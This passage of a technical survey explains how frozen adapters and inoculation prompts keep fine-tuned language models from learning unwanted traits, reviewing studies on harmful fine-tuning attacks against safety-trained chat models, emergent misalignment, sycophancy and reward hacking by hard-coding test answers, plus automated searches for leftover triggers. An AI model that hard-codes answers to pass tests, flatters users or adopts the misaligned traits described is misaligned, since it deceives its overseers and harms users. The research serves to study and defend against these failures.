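A successful probe shows that a linear classifier can recover the clue from the vector, but not that BERT's own final layer uses it, because that layer could give no weight to the direction that carries the clue. Mendelson and Belinkov's MNLI results include a case where extractability and performance didn't change together. Some debiased models did no better on the hard subset than ordinary ones, yet a linear probe could extract negation words from them more easily. A failed linear probe wouldn't show that the clue is absent either, since the vector could encode it in a form that only a more complex classifier can read.

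Behavioural evidence suggests that debiased models use the shortcut less. Mahabadi and colleagues compared the main model's loss on each example with the loss of a model that had learned only the shortcut. The two losses were less correlated after debiasing, meaning that the main model's mistakes resembled the biased model's less. Sanh and colleagues found the same with TinyBERT as the auxiliary model, but the correlation rose again when they added the ordinary loss.

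To test directly whether the model uses the clue, researchers would have to remove the direction that the probe relies on from the vector, run the final layer again, and see whether the answers change. If accuracy on HANS counterexamples fell, the model was using the clue to get them right, and if it rose, the model was still relying on the shortcut. Mendelson and Belinkov did not run this experiment, but they do compare their result with Gonen and Goldberg's 2019 finding that debiasing word vectors can hide gender bias without removing it. If the same is true here, training a new final layer on a debiased model's representations with biased data could bring the shortcut back.

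## Frozen adapters that carry the unwanted behaviour during training

A product of experts combines the auxiliary and main models only at the output, by adding their log-probabilities. An adapter instead changes the activations that every later layer receives, so training computes a single set of output probabilities and no separate prediction for the weights that researchers will keep.

### One network instead of two

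Suppose a network has two layers with one weight each, $w$ and then $u$, so that it turns an input $x$ into $uwx$. A frozen adapter adds $s$ to the first weight, and the output becomes:

$$u(w + s)x = uwx + usx$$

The adapter contributes the term $usx$. A frozen auxiliary model's contribution stays the same throughout training, but the adapter's contribution changes whenever training changes $u$, even though $s$ is frozen. Training also fits $u$ to the activation $(w + s)x$, but $u$ receives $wx$ once researchers remove the adapter.

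When the main and auxiliary models are separate, researchers can predict the odds the main model will learn by dividing the combined odds by the auxiliary's odds. They can't do this for an adapter inside a deep network, so they have to train the model and test it.

The gradient on the logits is still the predicted probability minus the target, so an adapter can reduce the pressure to learn. For example, if a chat model gives the first word of a harmful answer a probability of 0.01, the gradient on that word's logit is −0.99. An adapter that raises the probability to 0.95 changes the gradient to −0.05, about a twentieth as large.

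The training data differ too. Every answer in a chat model's fine-tuning data may show the unwanted trait, which leaves no counterexamples to teach a better rule, as in the ten-example case when all ten labels agree. The best possible result is then that the kept weights stay near their starting behaviour. That is enough if the starting model already refuses harmful requests, but it can't remove a trait the starting model already has.

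Over-absorption is still possible when the adapter shows more of the trait than the training data do. For example, if an adapter writes everything in capitals but only half the training answers are in capitals, the other half push the kept weights away from capitals.

Absorption means something different in research on gradient routing, where researchers also train the part they will discard. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), responses that a monitor flags for unintended behaviour do not update the adapter that researchers keep.

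### Security vectors

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, used a frozen adapter in this way two years before inoculation prompting. They wanted to let people fine-tune a safety-trained chat model on data that contains harmful answers without losing the safety training. Their "security vectors" are LoRA adapters, despite the name, and the method has four steps:

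1. Freeze the chat model's weights $\theta$ and train an adapter $\theta_s$ on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs.
2. Train the adapter further while letting the chat model's weights move, taking several steps on the adapter for every step on the chat model.
3. Freeze the adapter and fine-tune the chat model on the user's data with the adapter attached.
4. Remove the adapter.

Step 2 solves a nested problem, in which both sets of weights lower the loss on the harmful data:

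$$\arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D_{\text{harm}}}\Big[\min_{\theta_s} L\big(f(X;\theta;\theta_s),Y\big)\Big]$$

This rehearses the coming fine-tuning, so that the adapter still produces harmful answers after the chat model's weights have changed. It addresses the difficulty in the two-weight example, where the effect of $s$ depends on $u$. Step 3 is ordinary fine-tuning with the adapter present:

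$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D_{\text{sft}}}\, L\big(f(X;\theta;\theta_s^*),Y\big)$$

They tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat. GPT-3.5 scored each answer to a harmful request from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share of answers that scored 5, averaged over three sets of requests. The obedience data are ten examples with no harmful content that train the model to be an "absolutely obedient agent". The profiles are invented biographies that the model must memorise and repeat in a fixed format.

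| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary fine-tuning | With security vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 obedience examples | 60% | 0% |
| 10 harmful examples | 23% | 0% |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 55% | 0% |
| Profiles only | 4% | 0% |
| Profiles and 1,000 harmful examples | 54% | 0% |

The model memorised the profiles perfectly with the adapter attached, so the adapter had not simply stopped it from learning. The obedience data show selective learning more clearly. After fine-tuning with security vectors, the model called itself an absolutely obedient agent but still refused to explain how to shoplift. Its accuracy on school maths problems still fell after training on 1,000 harmful examples, from 22.2% to 20.5%, compared with 19.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues don't know whether the harmful data or the long training caused the drop.

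The tests on explicitly harmful data favoured the method because the 100 examples used to train the adapter came from the same dataset as the harmful fine-tuning examples, although the two sets did not overlap. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) therefore describes the result as a small demonstration that security vectors generalise within a domain.

The learning rate sets the size of each update to the weights. Protection also weakened when Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.005, five times the rate they had used to train the adapter. They suspected that such large changes in the surrounding model made the adapter less effective. Protection returned when they trained a new adapter at 0.005. They tested this on only 20 harmful requests, but the result fits the idea that the adapter's effect depends on weights that are still changing.

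Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) tested security vectors independently in *Representation Noising*, while developing their own defence. They fine-tuned the same chat model on harmful answers from BeaverTails, a large question-and-answer dataset, and used a classifier to score the model's answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). Before fine-tuning, the model scored 0.05.

| Learning rate | 1,000 examples, ordinary | 1,000 examples, security vectors | 10,000 examples, ordinary | 10,000 examples, security vectors |
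|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| 0.00006 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| 0.00008 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Security vectors remained effective at the lowest learning rate but mostly failed at the highest. In a separate test on toxic text, they roughly halved the toxicity scores at the two higher learning rates, from 0.74 to 0.36 and from 0.71 to 0.35.

This was only a partial replication. Rosati and colleagues trained their adapter on 10,000 harmful examples for one pass through the data, while Zhou's team used 100 examples and 30 passes. Rosati's team also skipped the nested optimisation in step 2 because Zhou's paper did not describe it in enough detail. That optimisation is meant to keep the adapter working as the model changes, so the complete method might have done better. However, the adapter and the attack used the same dataset, which should have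 helped the defence.

Both teams trained the adapter at a learning rate of 0.001. In Zhou's experiment the protection weakened only when the model was trained at a higher rate than that, but in Rosati's it had largely gone at less than a tenth of that rate. Keeping the model's learning rate below the adapter's therefore doesn't reliably preserve the protection. Harmfulness also rose with more data at the two higher rates, which fits the idea that without counterexamples an absorbing term slows the learning of a trait but doesn't prevent it.

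The optimiser may also contribute. Rosati and colleagues used Adam, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. When every training example is harmful, the adapter shrinks almost all the gradients at once, and Adam partly undoes the reduction. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhou's optimiser, Adafactor, rescales updates in a similar way.

### Giving an image adapter the pose it should not learn

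Goyal, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Shortcuts in Adapter Training via Providing the Shortcuts*, applied the same arrangement to image generation. They trained an adapter that takes a photograph of a person and makes a text-to-image model draw that person in new scenes. The usual way to train one is to give it a face cropped from a photo and have the model reproduce the whole photo.

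The loss rewards the adapter for passing on anything that helps reproduce the image, including head pose, expression and lighting, so the trained adapter copies these too. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for a person snarling, but the generated person smiles because the reference photo shows a smile.

They write $T$ for the target factor, here identity, and $C$ for the confounding factors, such as pose. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the adapter and $G$ the image model, ordinary training minimises the first expression below, and their method minimises the second:

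$$\mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathcal{L}(G(\mathcal{A}(X)),\,X)\big] \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathcal{L}(G(\mathcal{A}(X),\,\mathcal{S}_C(C)),\,X)\big]$$

$\mathcal{S}_C$ is a frozen module that supplies the confounding factors during training and is absent afterwards. One version uses a ControlNet, a network that steers an image model with maps, in this case of the pose and expression in each training photo. The other uses a LoRA adapter trained beforehand on the same photo collection, which learns the collection's general lighting and style.

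The ControlNet version is closer to product-of-experts debiasing than security vectors are, because the ControlNet receives different information for each photo, just as Clark's auxiliary model received different overlap features for each sentence pair. A harmful-answer adapter supplies much the same tendency on every example.

The table compares adapters that take a face as input. Pose error is the average difference in head angle between the generated image and the image the base model produces for the same prompt. Image distance is a general measure of how different those two images are.

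| Measure | Ordinary adapter training | With frozen LoRA | With frozen ControlNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-pose error (lower is better) | 16.1° | 13.3° | 12.7° |
| Expression similarity (higher is better) | 0.347 | 0.458 | 0.580 |
| Image distance (lower is better) | 0.480 | 0.433 | 0.394 |
| Face similarity to the reference photo (higher is better) | 0.715 | 0.671 | 0.712 |
| Identity score from a language model, out of 5 | 4.79 | 4.72 | 4.79 |

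With the ControlNet, head-pose error fell by about a fifth and identity barely changed. The identity measures are needed because the other three measures compare the result with the base model's own image, so an adapter that did nothing would score perfectly on them. The frozen LoRA also improved pose, but face similarity dropped. The LoRA had been trained on the same portraits later used to teach the adapter identity, so it may have absorbed a little of what the adapter was meant to learn.

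Adapters that take a whole body as input gave similar results. Body-pose error fell from 167 to 138 pixels, and face similarity rose slightly, from 0.573 to 0.586.

Goyal and colleagues trained on a few million internal images and have not released the data or code. They report no error bars, and they tried the method on only one fairly simple kind of adapter. PuLID, a specialised competitor, had a higher face similarity (0.774) but a much larger pose error (17.5°). The improvements in pose and expression are large enough to be convincing, but small differences in identity are hard to judge.

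### Inoculation adapters

Riché and colleagues adapted the idea to traits that generalise well beyond the training data. Their reference list includes neither Zhou's paper nor Goyal's, so they seem to have arrived at it from inoculation prompting. For each weight matrix $W$, they train and deploy:

$$\text{training: } W + B_I A_I + B_T A_T \qquad\qquad \text{deployment: } W + B_T A_T$$

$B_I A_I$ is the frozen inoculation adapter, and $B_T A_T$ is the task adapter, which learns from data that show the wanted and unwanted traits together.

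In one experiment, the wanted trait was answering in French and the unwanted trait was emergent misalignment. GPT-4.1 produced the task data by translating a dataset of reckless extreme-sports advice into French. Another model produced the inoculation adapter's training data by rewriting the answers in 5,000 unrelated conversations to make them badly misaligned. Riché and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the French advice with the frozen adapter attached, removed the adapter, and tested the model on questions unrelated to sport.

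They insist on a wanted trait that should itself generalise because a method that merely weakens training would otherwise look good. Setting the learning rate to zero prevents all misalignment, for instance. Their nine set-ups cover five model families:

| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Stating confidence levels | Poetic style |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | Citing academic sources | Emergent misalignment from medical advice |
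| OLMo 2, 32B | Technical terminology | Emergent misalignment from financial advice |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | French | Writing in capitals |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | French | Emergent misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| Qwen3, 32B | Advertising products | Emergent misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | French | Answering in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Writing in capitals | Hate speech |
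| Gemma 2, 27B (base model) | Writing in capitals | Sycophancy |

In most of the nine, attaching the inoculation adapter lowered the loss at the start of task training, because the adapter already accounted for part of the data. A lower initial loss is also a sign of absorption when an auxiliary model is used.

To combine the set-ups, they rescale each score so that 0 is the level in the original model. For the unwanted trait, 1 is the level after ordinary fine-tuning. For the wanted trait, 1 is the level after fine-tuning on clean data that contain only the wanted trait. They clip scores to this range, which is reasonable for averaging but would hide over-absorption, because a model less sycophantic than the original gets the same score as one that matches it.

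On average, the plain inoculation adapter suppressed the unwanted trait most strongly, but it kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting or preventative steering. *Concept ablation fine-tuning* and *KL regularisation* did worse on average. The first removes directions linked to the trait from the activations during training, and the second penalises the model for changing its answers to neutral questions. The answers were about as coherent as those of models trained on clean data, so garbled output does not explain the suppression.

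The size of the advantage over prompting and steering is unclear. Riché and colleagues say the confidence intervals are too wide for firm conclusions outside these set-ups, and results varied a lot between set-ups. The intervals also omit some uncertainty. For emergent misalignment, each set-up's interval treats 480 answers as independent, although they come from only 48 questions. Their default settings use one random seed, and on HANS the differences between training runs were large enough to change the ranking of methods.

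Some choices worked against the new method. In the four set-ups with emergent misalignment, each inoculation adapter was a first attempt with a fixed recipe, but was compared with the best of three prompts or the best of three steering vectors. But Tan, who proposed the method, had run earlier experiments that gave no positive results and that the paper leaves out.

### Gates that let the adapter switch itself down

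To recover more of the wanted trait, they also tried a *gated* inoculation adapter. At each token, a small trainable gate looks at the activation $x_t$ entering a layer and decides how much of the frozen adapter to apply:

$$g(x_t) = \sigma(W_g x_t + b_g), \qquad \Delta(x_t) = B_I\big(g(x_t) \odot A_I x_t\big)$$

The function σ maps each number to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies element by element, so each of the adapter's 32 components has its own gate. All gates start half open. They train 30 times faster than the task adapter so that they settle before the task adapter learns much.

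The *complementary* version puts a gate on each adapted part of the network and also scales down the task adapter when the frozen one is on:

$$\Delta(x_t) = B_I\big(g(x_t) \odot A_I x_t\big) + B_T\big((1 - g(x_t)) \odot A_T x_t\big)$$

The plain gate kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering did and suppressed the unwanted trait more. The complementary gate kept about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary fine-tuning did and suppressed the unwanted trait about as much as preventative steering did, but the answers were less coherent in three set-ups.

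These gates resemble $g(x)$ in Clark's learned-mixin and share its weakness. Wherever the gate closes, training again pushes the trait into the weights that researchers keep. Clark and colleagues countered this with an entropy penalty, whereas Riché's gates rely on the head start from faster training.

The complementary version has a further mismatch, because the task adapter runs at reduced strength during training but at full strength in deployment, once the gates are removed. This could make both traits stronger in the deployed model than they were in training, and might also explain some of the lost coherence.

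### Traits that a prompt cannot bring out

Inoculation prompting works best when the prompt makes the starting model show the unwanted trait strongly. The prompts in the last three set-ups in the table don't do this. An adapter needs only examples to train on, not a prompt that elicits the trait.

In the cipher set-up, the fine-tuning data consist of French answers in code. The first letter of each word moves 7 places along the alphabet, the second 8, and so on, so "chat" becomes "jpjd". The starting model couldn't follow an instruction to write this way, and the inoculation prompt didn't stop it from learning the cipher. With each of the three kinds of inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though it never saw an ordinary French word in training. However, the adapters had little to suppress, because ordinary fine-tuning on 50,000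 examples raised the quality of the decoded French to only a little over 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A product of experts probably could not do this. Its main model contributes directly to the probability of each output token, and every French token in the data is encoded, so predicting ordinary French words would not help. An adapter inside the network can encode whatever the other layers have prepared, so the task adapter can learn the French alone. The outcome is harder to calculate without a clean separation between two models, but the lack of separation is probably why the method worked here.

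For hate speech, the safety-trained model refused to follow the inoculation prompt, and inoculation prompting did not suppress the trait. An inoculation adapter trained on answers from an uncensored model did suppress it.

The Gemma model is a base model, so it has not been trained to follow instructions, and prompts have little reliable effect on it. An adapter trained directly on sycophantic conversations would have learned both sycophancy and instruction-following, leaving little training pressure on the task adapter to learn to follow instructions. Riché and colleagues therefore first trained a temporary adapter to follow instructions and kept it attached while the inoculation adapter learned sycophancy, so that the temporary adapter would absorb the instruction-following. In this set-up, only the three inoculation-adapter methods reduced sycophancy, and only partly. Preventative steering,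 which had worked in the other two set-ups, did not reduce it.

### What the frozen adapter has to contain

Attaching any frozen adapter changes training, so some of the benefit might not depend on the trait the adapter carries. Riché and colleagues tested two control adapters in all nine set-ups. The first had random weights of the same overall size and performed about the same as ordinary fine-tuning. The second had learned an unrelated trait, such as writing in capitals when the trait to suppress was emergent misalignment. It suppressed the unwanted trait in several set-ups, though significantly less than the right adapter did.

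The unrelated adapter also reduced the wanted trait. Riché and colleagues think both traits may have become tied to the adapter's presence, so that they weakened when the adapter was removed. If so, part of the ordinary inoculation adapter's effect is probably conditionalisation too, and this may partly explain why it loses some of the wanted behaviour.

The adapter's training data seem to matter less, provided they show the right trait. In six set-ups, Riché and colleagues compared adapters trained on unrelated conversations with adapters trained on the task's own questions, with answers rewritten to show only the unwanted trait. They measured the strength of suppression as:

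$$\text{suppression} = \frac{U_{\text{ordinary}} - U_{\text{method}}}{U_{\text{ordinary}} - U_{\text{start}}}$$

$U$ is the level of the unwanted trait, measured after ordinary fine-tuning, after the method being tested, and in the starting model. A score of 1 means complete suppression. The average results for the two kinds of adapter fell within each other's confidence intervals. One adapter could therefore serve many tasks, but all the unrelated conversations came from varied collections, and a narrower set might work less well.

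### Looking for leftover triggers

To test for conditionalisation, Riché and colleagues looked for triggers, meaning prompts that bring the unwanted trait back without asking for it. They used three set-ups, with 1,920 answers for each model and type of prompt. For models whose inoculation prompt was "You give dangerous extreme sports advice", the test prompts included:

| Resemblance to the inoculation prompt | Example |
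|---|---|
| Similar structure | "You give thorough safe sports advice." |
| Negation | "You do not give dangerous extreme sports advice." |
| Shared keywords | "You are a sports historian specialising in extreme sports and notable athletes." |
| Same subject | "You work at an adventure sports retailer helping customers choose equipment." |

Models trained with inoculation prompting showed the unwanted trait again under prompts of all these kinds. The plain inoculation adapter produced no new triggers in the three set-ups. The gated version produced a few weak ones, and the complementary version produced clear ones in two set-ups, though these were weaker than those from inoculation prompting. So the variants that kept more of the wanted trait also produced more triggers.

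Some prompts raise the trait even in the original model, so Riché and colleagues suggest subtracting that effect:

$$\text{trigger strength} = \big[U_{\text{trained}}(P) - U_{\text{trained}}(N)\big] - \big[U_{\text{start}}(P) - U_{\text{start}}(N)\big]$$

$P$ is the test prompt and $N$ is a neutral one. If a prompt raises the trait by 10 points in the trained model and by 7 in the original, training added 3. The charts show raw values, so readers have to make this correction themselves. In another set-up, where the unwanted trait was poetic style, prompts about creative writing brought out slightly more poetry after training with either a prompt or an adapter than in the original model.

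Because these handwritten prompts could miss some triggers, Riché and colleagues also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model searches for prompts that make another misbehave. Petri held 20 ten-turn conversations with each model in the two extreme-sports set-ups. They then pooled the 50 worst prompts found for each model and tested every model on all of them. The pooled prompts did not make models trained with plain or gated inoculation adapters more misaligned than the original model. They call this weak evidence that the triggers are absent or much reduced.

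They argue that a trait tied to the adapter can't come back at deployment because the adapter is no longer there. They also suggest that whatever the task adapter does learn of the trait builds on the inoculation adapter and stops working without it. That would explain the test results, but it would mean that some of the trait is still there but dormant. Putting the auxiliary back at test time restored the old failures in Utama's debiased classifiers. Fine-tuning a finished model on a little of the original data might show whether the trait returns faster than it first appeared.

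Prompts that openly request the unwanted trait still elicit it after training with any of these methods, and do so less strongly after fine-tuning on clean data. Riché and colleagues suspect that any fine-tuning undoes some of the model's training to refuse harmful requests. In their post *inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting*, they add that triggers linked to the subject of the task data may also persist. They have not studied the method in reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own responses. An attached adapter would make those responses show more of the unwanted trait, and they expect it to distort what the model tries out, much as an inoculation prompt does.

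## Prompts that ask for the unwanted trait during training

Before an adapter can absorb a trait, researchers have to collect examples of the trait and train the adapter on them. With inoculation prompting, they only have to write a sentence. The method also works when researchers can't access a model's weights. Tan and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which accepts training text but doesn't expose the weights.

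### Changing the prompt and nothing else

One of the datasets that Wichers and colleagues used contains Python problems, each with one visible test. Every response hard-codes the value that the test checks for, so it passes the test and fails on other inputs. This is an example of *reward hacking*, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Their procedure has five steps:

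1. Write an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case".
2. Check how often the starting model shows the behaviour when it gets this instruction.
3. Add the instruction to every training prompt $x$, which turns each pair $(x, y)$ into $(x', y)$. The response $y$ stays the same.
4. Fine-tune on the new pairs with the ordinary loss.
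5. Use the finished model with ordinary prompts.

Tan's group puts the instruction in the system prompt, the text that comes before a conversation. Wichers's group puts it in the user's message, because in early trials the model kept more of the wanted skill that way.

The method worked on the Python data even when every training response was a hack. After training with two of the four inoculation prompts, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2 model wrote more correct solutions than before. The model could still learn Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the hacked answers. Prompts with unrelated instructions, such as avoiding C#, did much worse.

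Both groups give the same explanation. If the instruction already makes the model hack, the gradient is small, so training changes the model little, just as with a frozen adapter that carries the trait.

Wichers's group started with a different theory. In the discussion under the two groups' joint post, one member recalls expecting the instruction to keep the model obedient, since a model that hacks on request isn't learning to defy its user. This researcher now thinks the instruction matters because it makes the model behave worse than the training data, so that training doesn't strengthen a habit of hacking. The researcher changed their mind because of a test that added the hacking instruction to correct solutions, which disobey it. If the obedience theory were right, this should have taught the model to ignore instructions, but it did no significant harm to the model's coding. A later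 check did find reduced instruction-following in one case, a model trained the same way on replies to Reddit posts.

### One habit out of two

In their Spanish and capitals experiment, Tan and colleagues took short maths problems from GSM8K, a standard dataset, and had GPT-4o rewrite the worked answers in Spanish, in capital letters. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the result and asked it 100 general questions from a different collection.

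| Instruction during training | Spanish at test time | Capitals at test time |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| "You always speak in Spanish" | Almost never | Often |
| "You always capitalize your responses" | Yes | Almost never |

The instruction about Spanish also weakened the learning of capitals in GPT-4.1, though not in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Tan and colleagues don't know why.

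In a second experiment, half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. Adding the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish half made the model reliably answer in French, and adding a French instruction to only the French half made it reliably answer in Spanish. This version requires someone to label which examples show the unwanted habit, but it lets the prompt differ from one example to the next, as an auxiliary model's prediction does.

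### Why a prompt about malice prevents emergent misalignment

Tan and colleagues then tried one instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, harmless-looking reward hacks and odd tastes in art and music. The instruction substantially lowered the rate of misaligned answers in all three. The models still learned the narrow behaviours, such as writing insecure code, probably because the instruction describes a general character and doesn't mention code.

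Their explanation is close to that of Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, but they add that the prompt accounts for the malice in advance. To apply the persona formula, suppose a model has two personas. The malicious one has a weight of 1% and writes insecure code 90% of the time, while the ordinary assistant has a weight of 99% and writes it 1% of the time. Given an insecure answer in the training data, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the malicious persona wrote it at 48%. The pull on that persona's logit is this probability minus its 1% weight, or 0.47.

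| Training prompt | Malicious persona, before the answer | Malicious persona, after the answer | Pull toward it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 1% | 48% | 0.47 |
| Harmless reason given, so the ordinary assistant complies half the time | 1% | 2% | 0.01 |
| "You are malicious", so the persona's weight is already 95% | 95% | 99.9% | 0.05 |

The numbers are invented, but they show that two different kinds of prompt can remove the pull. One gives an innocent persona a reason to write the bad answer, as in Betley's educational control, and the other makes the malicious persona likely from the start. Tan and colleagues also regard the educational control as a kind of inoculation.

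An inoculation prompt only works if its meaning is related to the trait. On the insecure-code data, a general prompt about malice worked, and so did a specific one about code with subtle errors. A meaningless trigger string did not work. A placebo copied the specific prompt almost word for word but replaced the part about errors with a remark that users often ask for code. It did not work either, so extra text alone does not produce the benefit.

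In another test, they first taught a Qwen model that "Alice" answers in capitals and "Bob" answers in Spanish, then fine-tuned it on capitalised Spanish. Putting "You are Bob" in the prompt during fine-tuning held back Spanish about as well as asking for Spanish outright. This is good evidence that a prompt works through what the model already associates with it, since "Bob" had no link to Spanish before the first round of training. "You are Alice" held back capitals less well than a direct request, which shows that an association can be present but too weak to absorb much.

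*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a 2026 paper, adds a larger placebo comparison. *Alignment pretraining* means curating the text that a model first learns from, so that it starts out with better tendencies. The experiments use two models of 6.9 billion parameters pretrained this way and a third pretrained on unfiltered text. After fine-tuning, all three gave misaligned answers 6.6% to 7.3% of the time. Adding a strong inoculation prompt during fine-tuning lowered the rate to between 0.2% and 0.3%, and prompts that elicited the trait reduced misalignment more than placebos did.

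The paper's main claim is that the two methods don't interfere. It relies on an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a margin that researchers choose. The effect of inoculation on the curated models matched its effect on the unfiltered one to within 3 percentage points, which is a wide margin when the whole effect is about 7 points. But all three models ended up near zero with the strong prompt, so any interference there was too small to matter much.

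The benefit is sometimes smaller. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), inoculation lowered the rate of misaligned answers only from 11% to 6% in models that came to identify as Hitler after fine-tuning.

### Prompts for mixed data

A prompt can also describe some of the training examples and misdescribe the rest. Tan and colleagues built a dataset of 6,000 insecure programs, each following a request that contained a trigger string, and 6,000 secure programs whose requests had no trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that was misaligned whenever the trigger appeared. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" did little to prevent this. A prompt that described the assistant as malicious only when an unusual token was present prevented most of the misalignment, even though it didn't name the token.

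Tan's group concluded that the prompt should accurately describe all the data. Wichers's group, however, mixed hacked and correct Python solutions in equal parts, put the hacking instruction on every prompt, and got a model that coded better than the starting one.

The two results may be compatible. In Tan's data the trigger marks which examples are insecure, so the model can learn the trigger regardless of the prompt's wording about malice. Nothing in the Python prompts marks the hacked examples. Under a prompt that makes the model hack more than half the time, training on the correct solutions moves the weights away from hacking. The same effect was over-absorption in the ten-example case, but it does no harm when nobody wants the behaviour.

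### A planted shortcut in restaurant reviews

Among experiments on inoculation prompting, Wichers's sentiment task is the most similar to a debiasing experiment. The unwanted pattern is a false cue in the input, as in MNLI, and the model chooses from a few fixed answers. Llama 3 8B rates reviews from the CEBaB dataset on a scale from 0 to 4, and every prompt lists the subjects that the review mentions, such as "food, service". For training, Wichers and colleagues kept reviews that mention ambiance only if they scored 3 or 4, and other reviews only if they scored 0, 1 or 2. In the test set, the reviews that mention ambiance have the lower scores.

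They measured accuracy for each of the five scores separately and averaged the results, so a model couldn't do well by favouring a common score. They ran each condition with at least ten random seeds, more than most of the debiasing papers used. A model trained on reviews without the false pattern served as the upper bound, as in Clark's artificial datasets.

The six inoculation prompts all describe the same pattern:

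- "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews."
- The same statement, about reviews "with ambiance in the Review categories".
- The same statement, about reviews "about ambiance".
- A statement of the exact scores: 3 or 4 with ambiance, and 0, 1 or 2 without.
- An instruction to give reviews with the ambiance category a higher sentiment.
- The same instruction, about reviews "with review category ambiance".

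All six prompts beat an ordinary training prompt followed by a cautionary instruction at test time, and the best one recovered most of the lost accuracy. Stating the pattern as a fact worked better than instructing the model to follow it, and pointing to the category list worked better than the looser phrase "about ambiance". Giving the exact scores worked slightly worse than stating the general tendency. Two control prompts that made the same claim about food or shoe size did much worse than the true descriptions.

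The category list makes the shortcut easier for the model to learn, but also easier to refer to in the prompt. To check whether this mattered, Wichers and colleagues built a second version without the list, in which reviews that mention food always score 3 or 4, so the model had to notice for itself that a review was about food. Inoculation prompting again beat all the baselines.

The design differs from a standard experiment on word overlap in several ways:

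| | Word overlap in MNLI | Ambiance in restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the shortcut | Crowd workers' habits | Filtering by the researchers |
| Counterexamples in training | A few | None |
| Test set | HANS: half the pairs follow the shortcut | Every review reverses it |
| Absorbing term | A separate model trained on overlap features | A sentence that the main model applies |
| Prior skill at the task | A pretrained BERT that has not yet learned the labels | A chat model that can already judge reviews |

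The lack of counterexamples should be a serious problem. In the ten-example case, the shortcut always holds, so training still pushes the main model toward it, and an auxiliary model can weaken that push but never cancel it. The problem is milder in the reviews, because ambiance only narrows the score to 3 or 4.

Suppose the right score is 4, and the main model initially gives each of the five scores a probability of 0.2. Ordinary training pushes the logit for 4 up with a force of 0.8 and each of the others down with a force of 0.2. Now add an auxiliary model that uses only the ambiance rule and gives 3 and 4 a probability of 0.5 each. The combined prediction is also 0.5 for each, so training pushes 4 up and 3 down with a force of 0.5 and leaves 0, 1 and 2 alone. The main model learns to tell very good reviews from good ones, but not good reviews from bad ones.

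The model must therefore already be able to tell good from bad, as a chat model can. An inoculation prompt does not have such an exact effect on the probabilities, but the same reasoning probably explains how inoculation can recover accuracy on data that never contradict the shortcut. A BERT classifier that has not learned the MNLI labels before training has much less to rely on.

The test set has the weakness that Teney and colleagues found in VQA-CP. Every test review reverses the pattern, so a model that had learned to associate ambiance with low scores would do very well. The best prompt fell short of the ceiling, so nothing suggests that this happened, but accuracy on a reversed test can't rule it out. Wichers and colleagues used a measure that could detect it. To assess how strongly a prompt brings out the shortcut, they subtracted a model's accuracy on reversed reviews from its accuracy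 on reviews that follow the pattern. For a finished model, a difference near zero would mean that it ignores ambiance, and a negative difference would mean that it learned the pattern backwards.

### Prompts that bring out the trait more strongly protect better

Step 2 of the inoculation procedure corresponds to running an auxiliary model on counterexamples before training the main model. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each candidate prompt brought out the unwanted behaviour in the starting model, then correlated this with how well the prompt worked during training.

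| Task | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Llama 3, 8B | 0.90 |
| Toxic replies to Reddit posts | Qwen 2, 7B base | 0.69 |
| Agreeing with the user's arithmetic | Gemma, 2B | 0.57 |
| Hard-coded test answers | Mixtral | 0.57 |
| Hard-coded test answers | Qwen 2, 7B base | None: no inoculation prompt brought out the behaviour |

These figures include neutral and unrelated prompts, which neither bring out the behaviour nor prevent it. Part of each correlation therefore comes from separating relevant prompts from irrelevant ones, which is easier than choosing among the relevant ones.

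This check can be an unreliable way to choose a prompt. In the arithmetic task, three prompts brought out a lot of agreement and still worked poorly. A prompt that told the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct protected much better than the same prompt with "respond" in place of "behave". Prompts asking for praise mostly failed to reduce agreement but did reduce praise, so each prompt suppressed roughly what it named. Conversely, putting an example of a hacked solution in the prompt brought out no hacking from Mixtral but worked well during training. Some prompts also protected the Qwen base model without bringing out any hacking, which Wichers and colleagues attribute to the model's poor instruction-following. The check is most dependable for discarding prompts, since every prompt in the arithmetic task that brought out no extra agreement also failed to protect.

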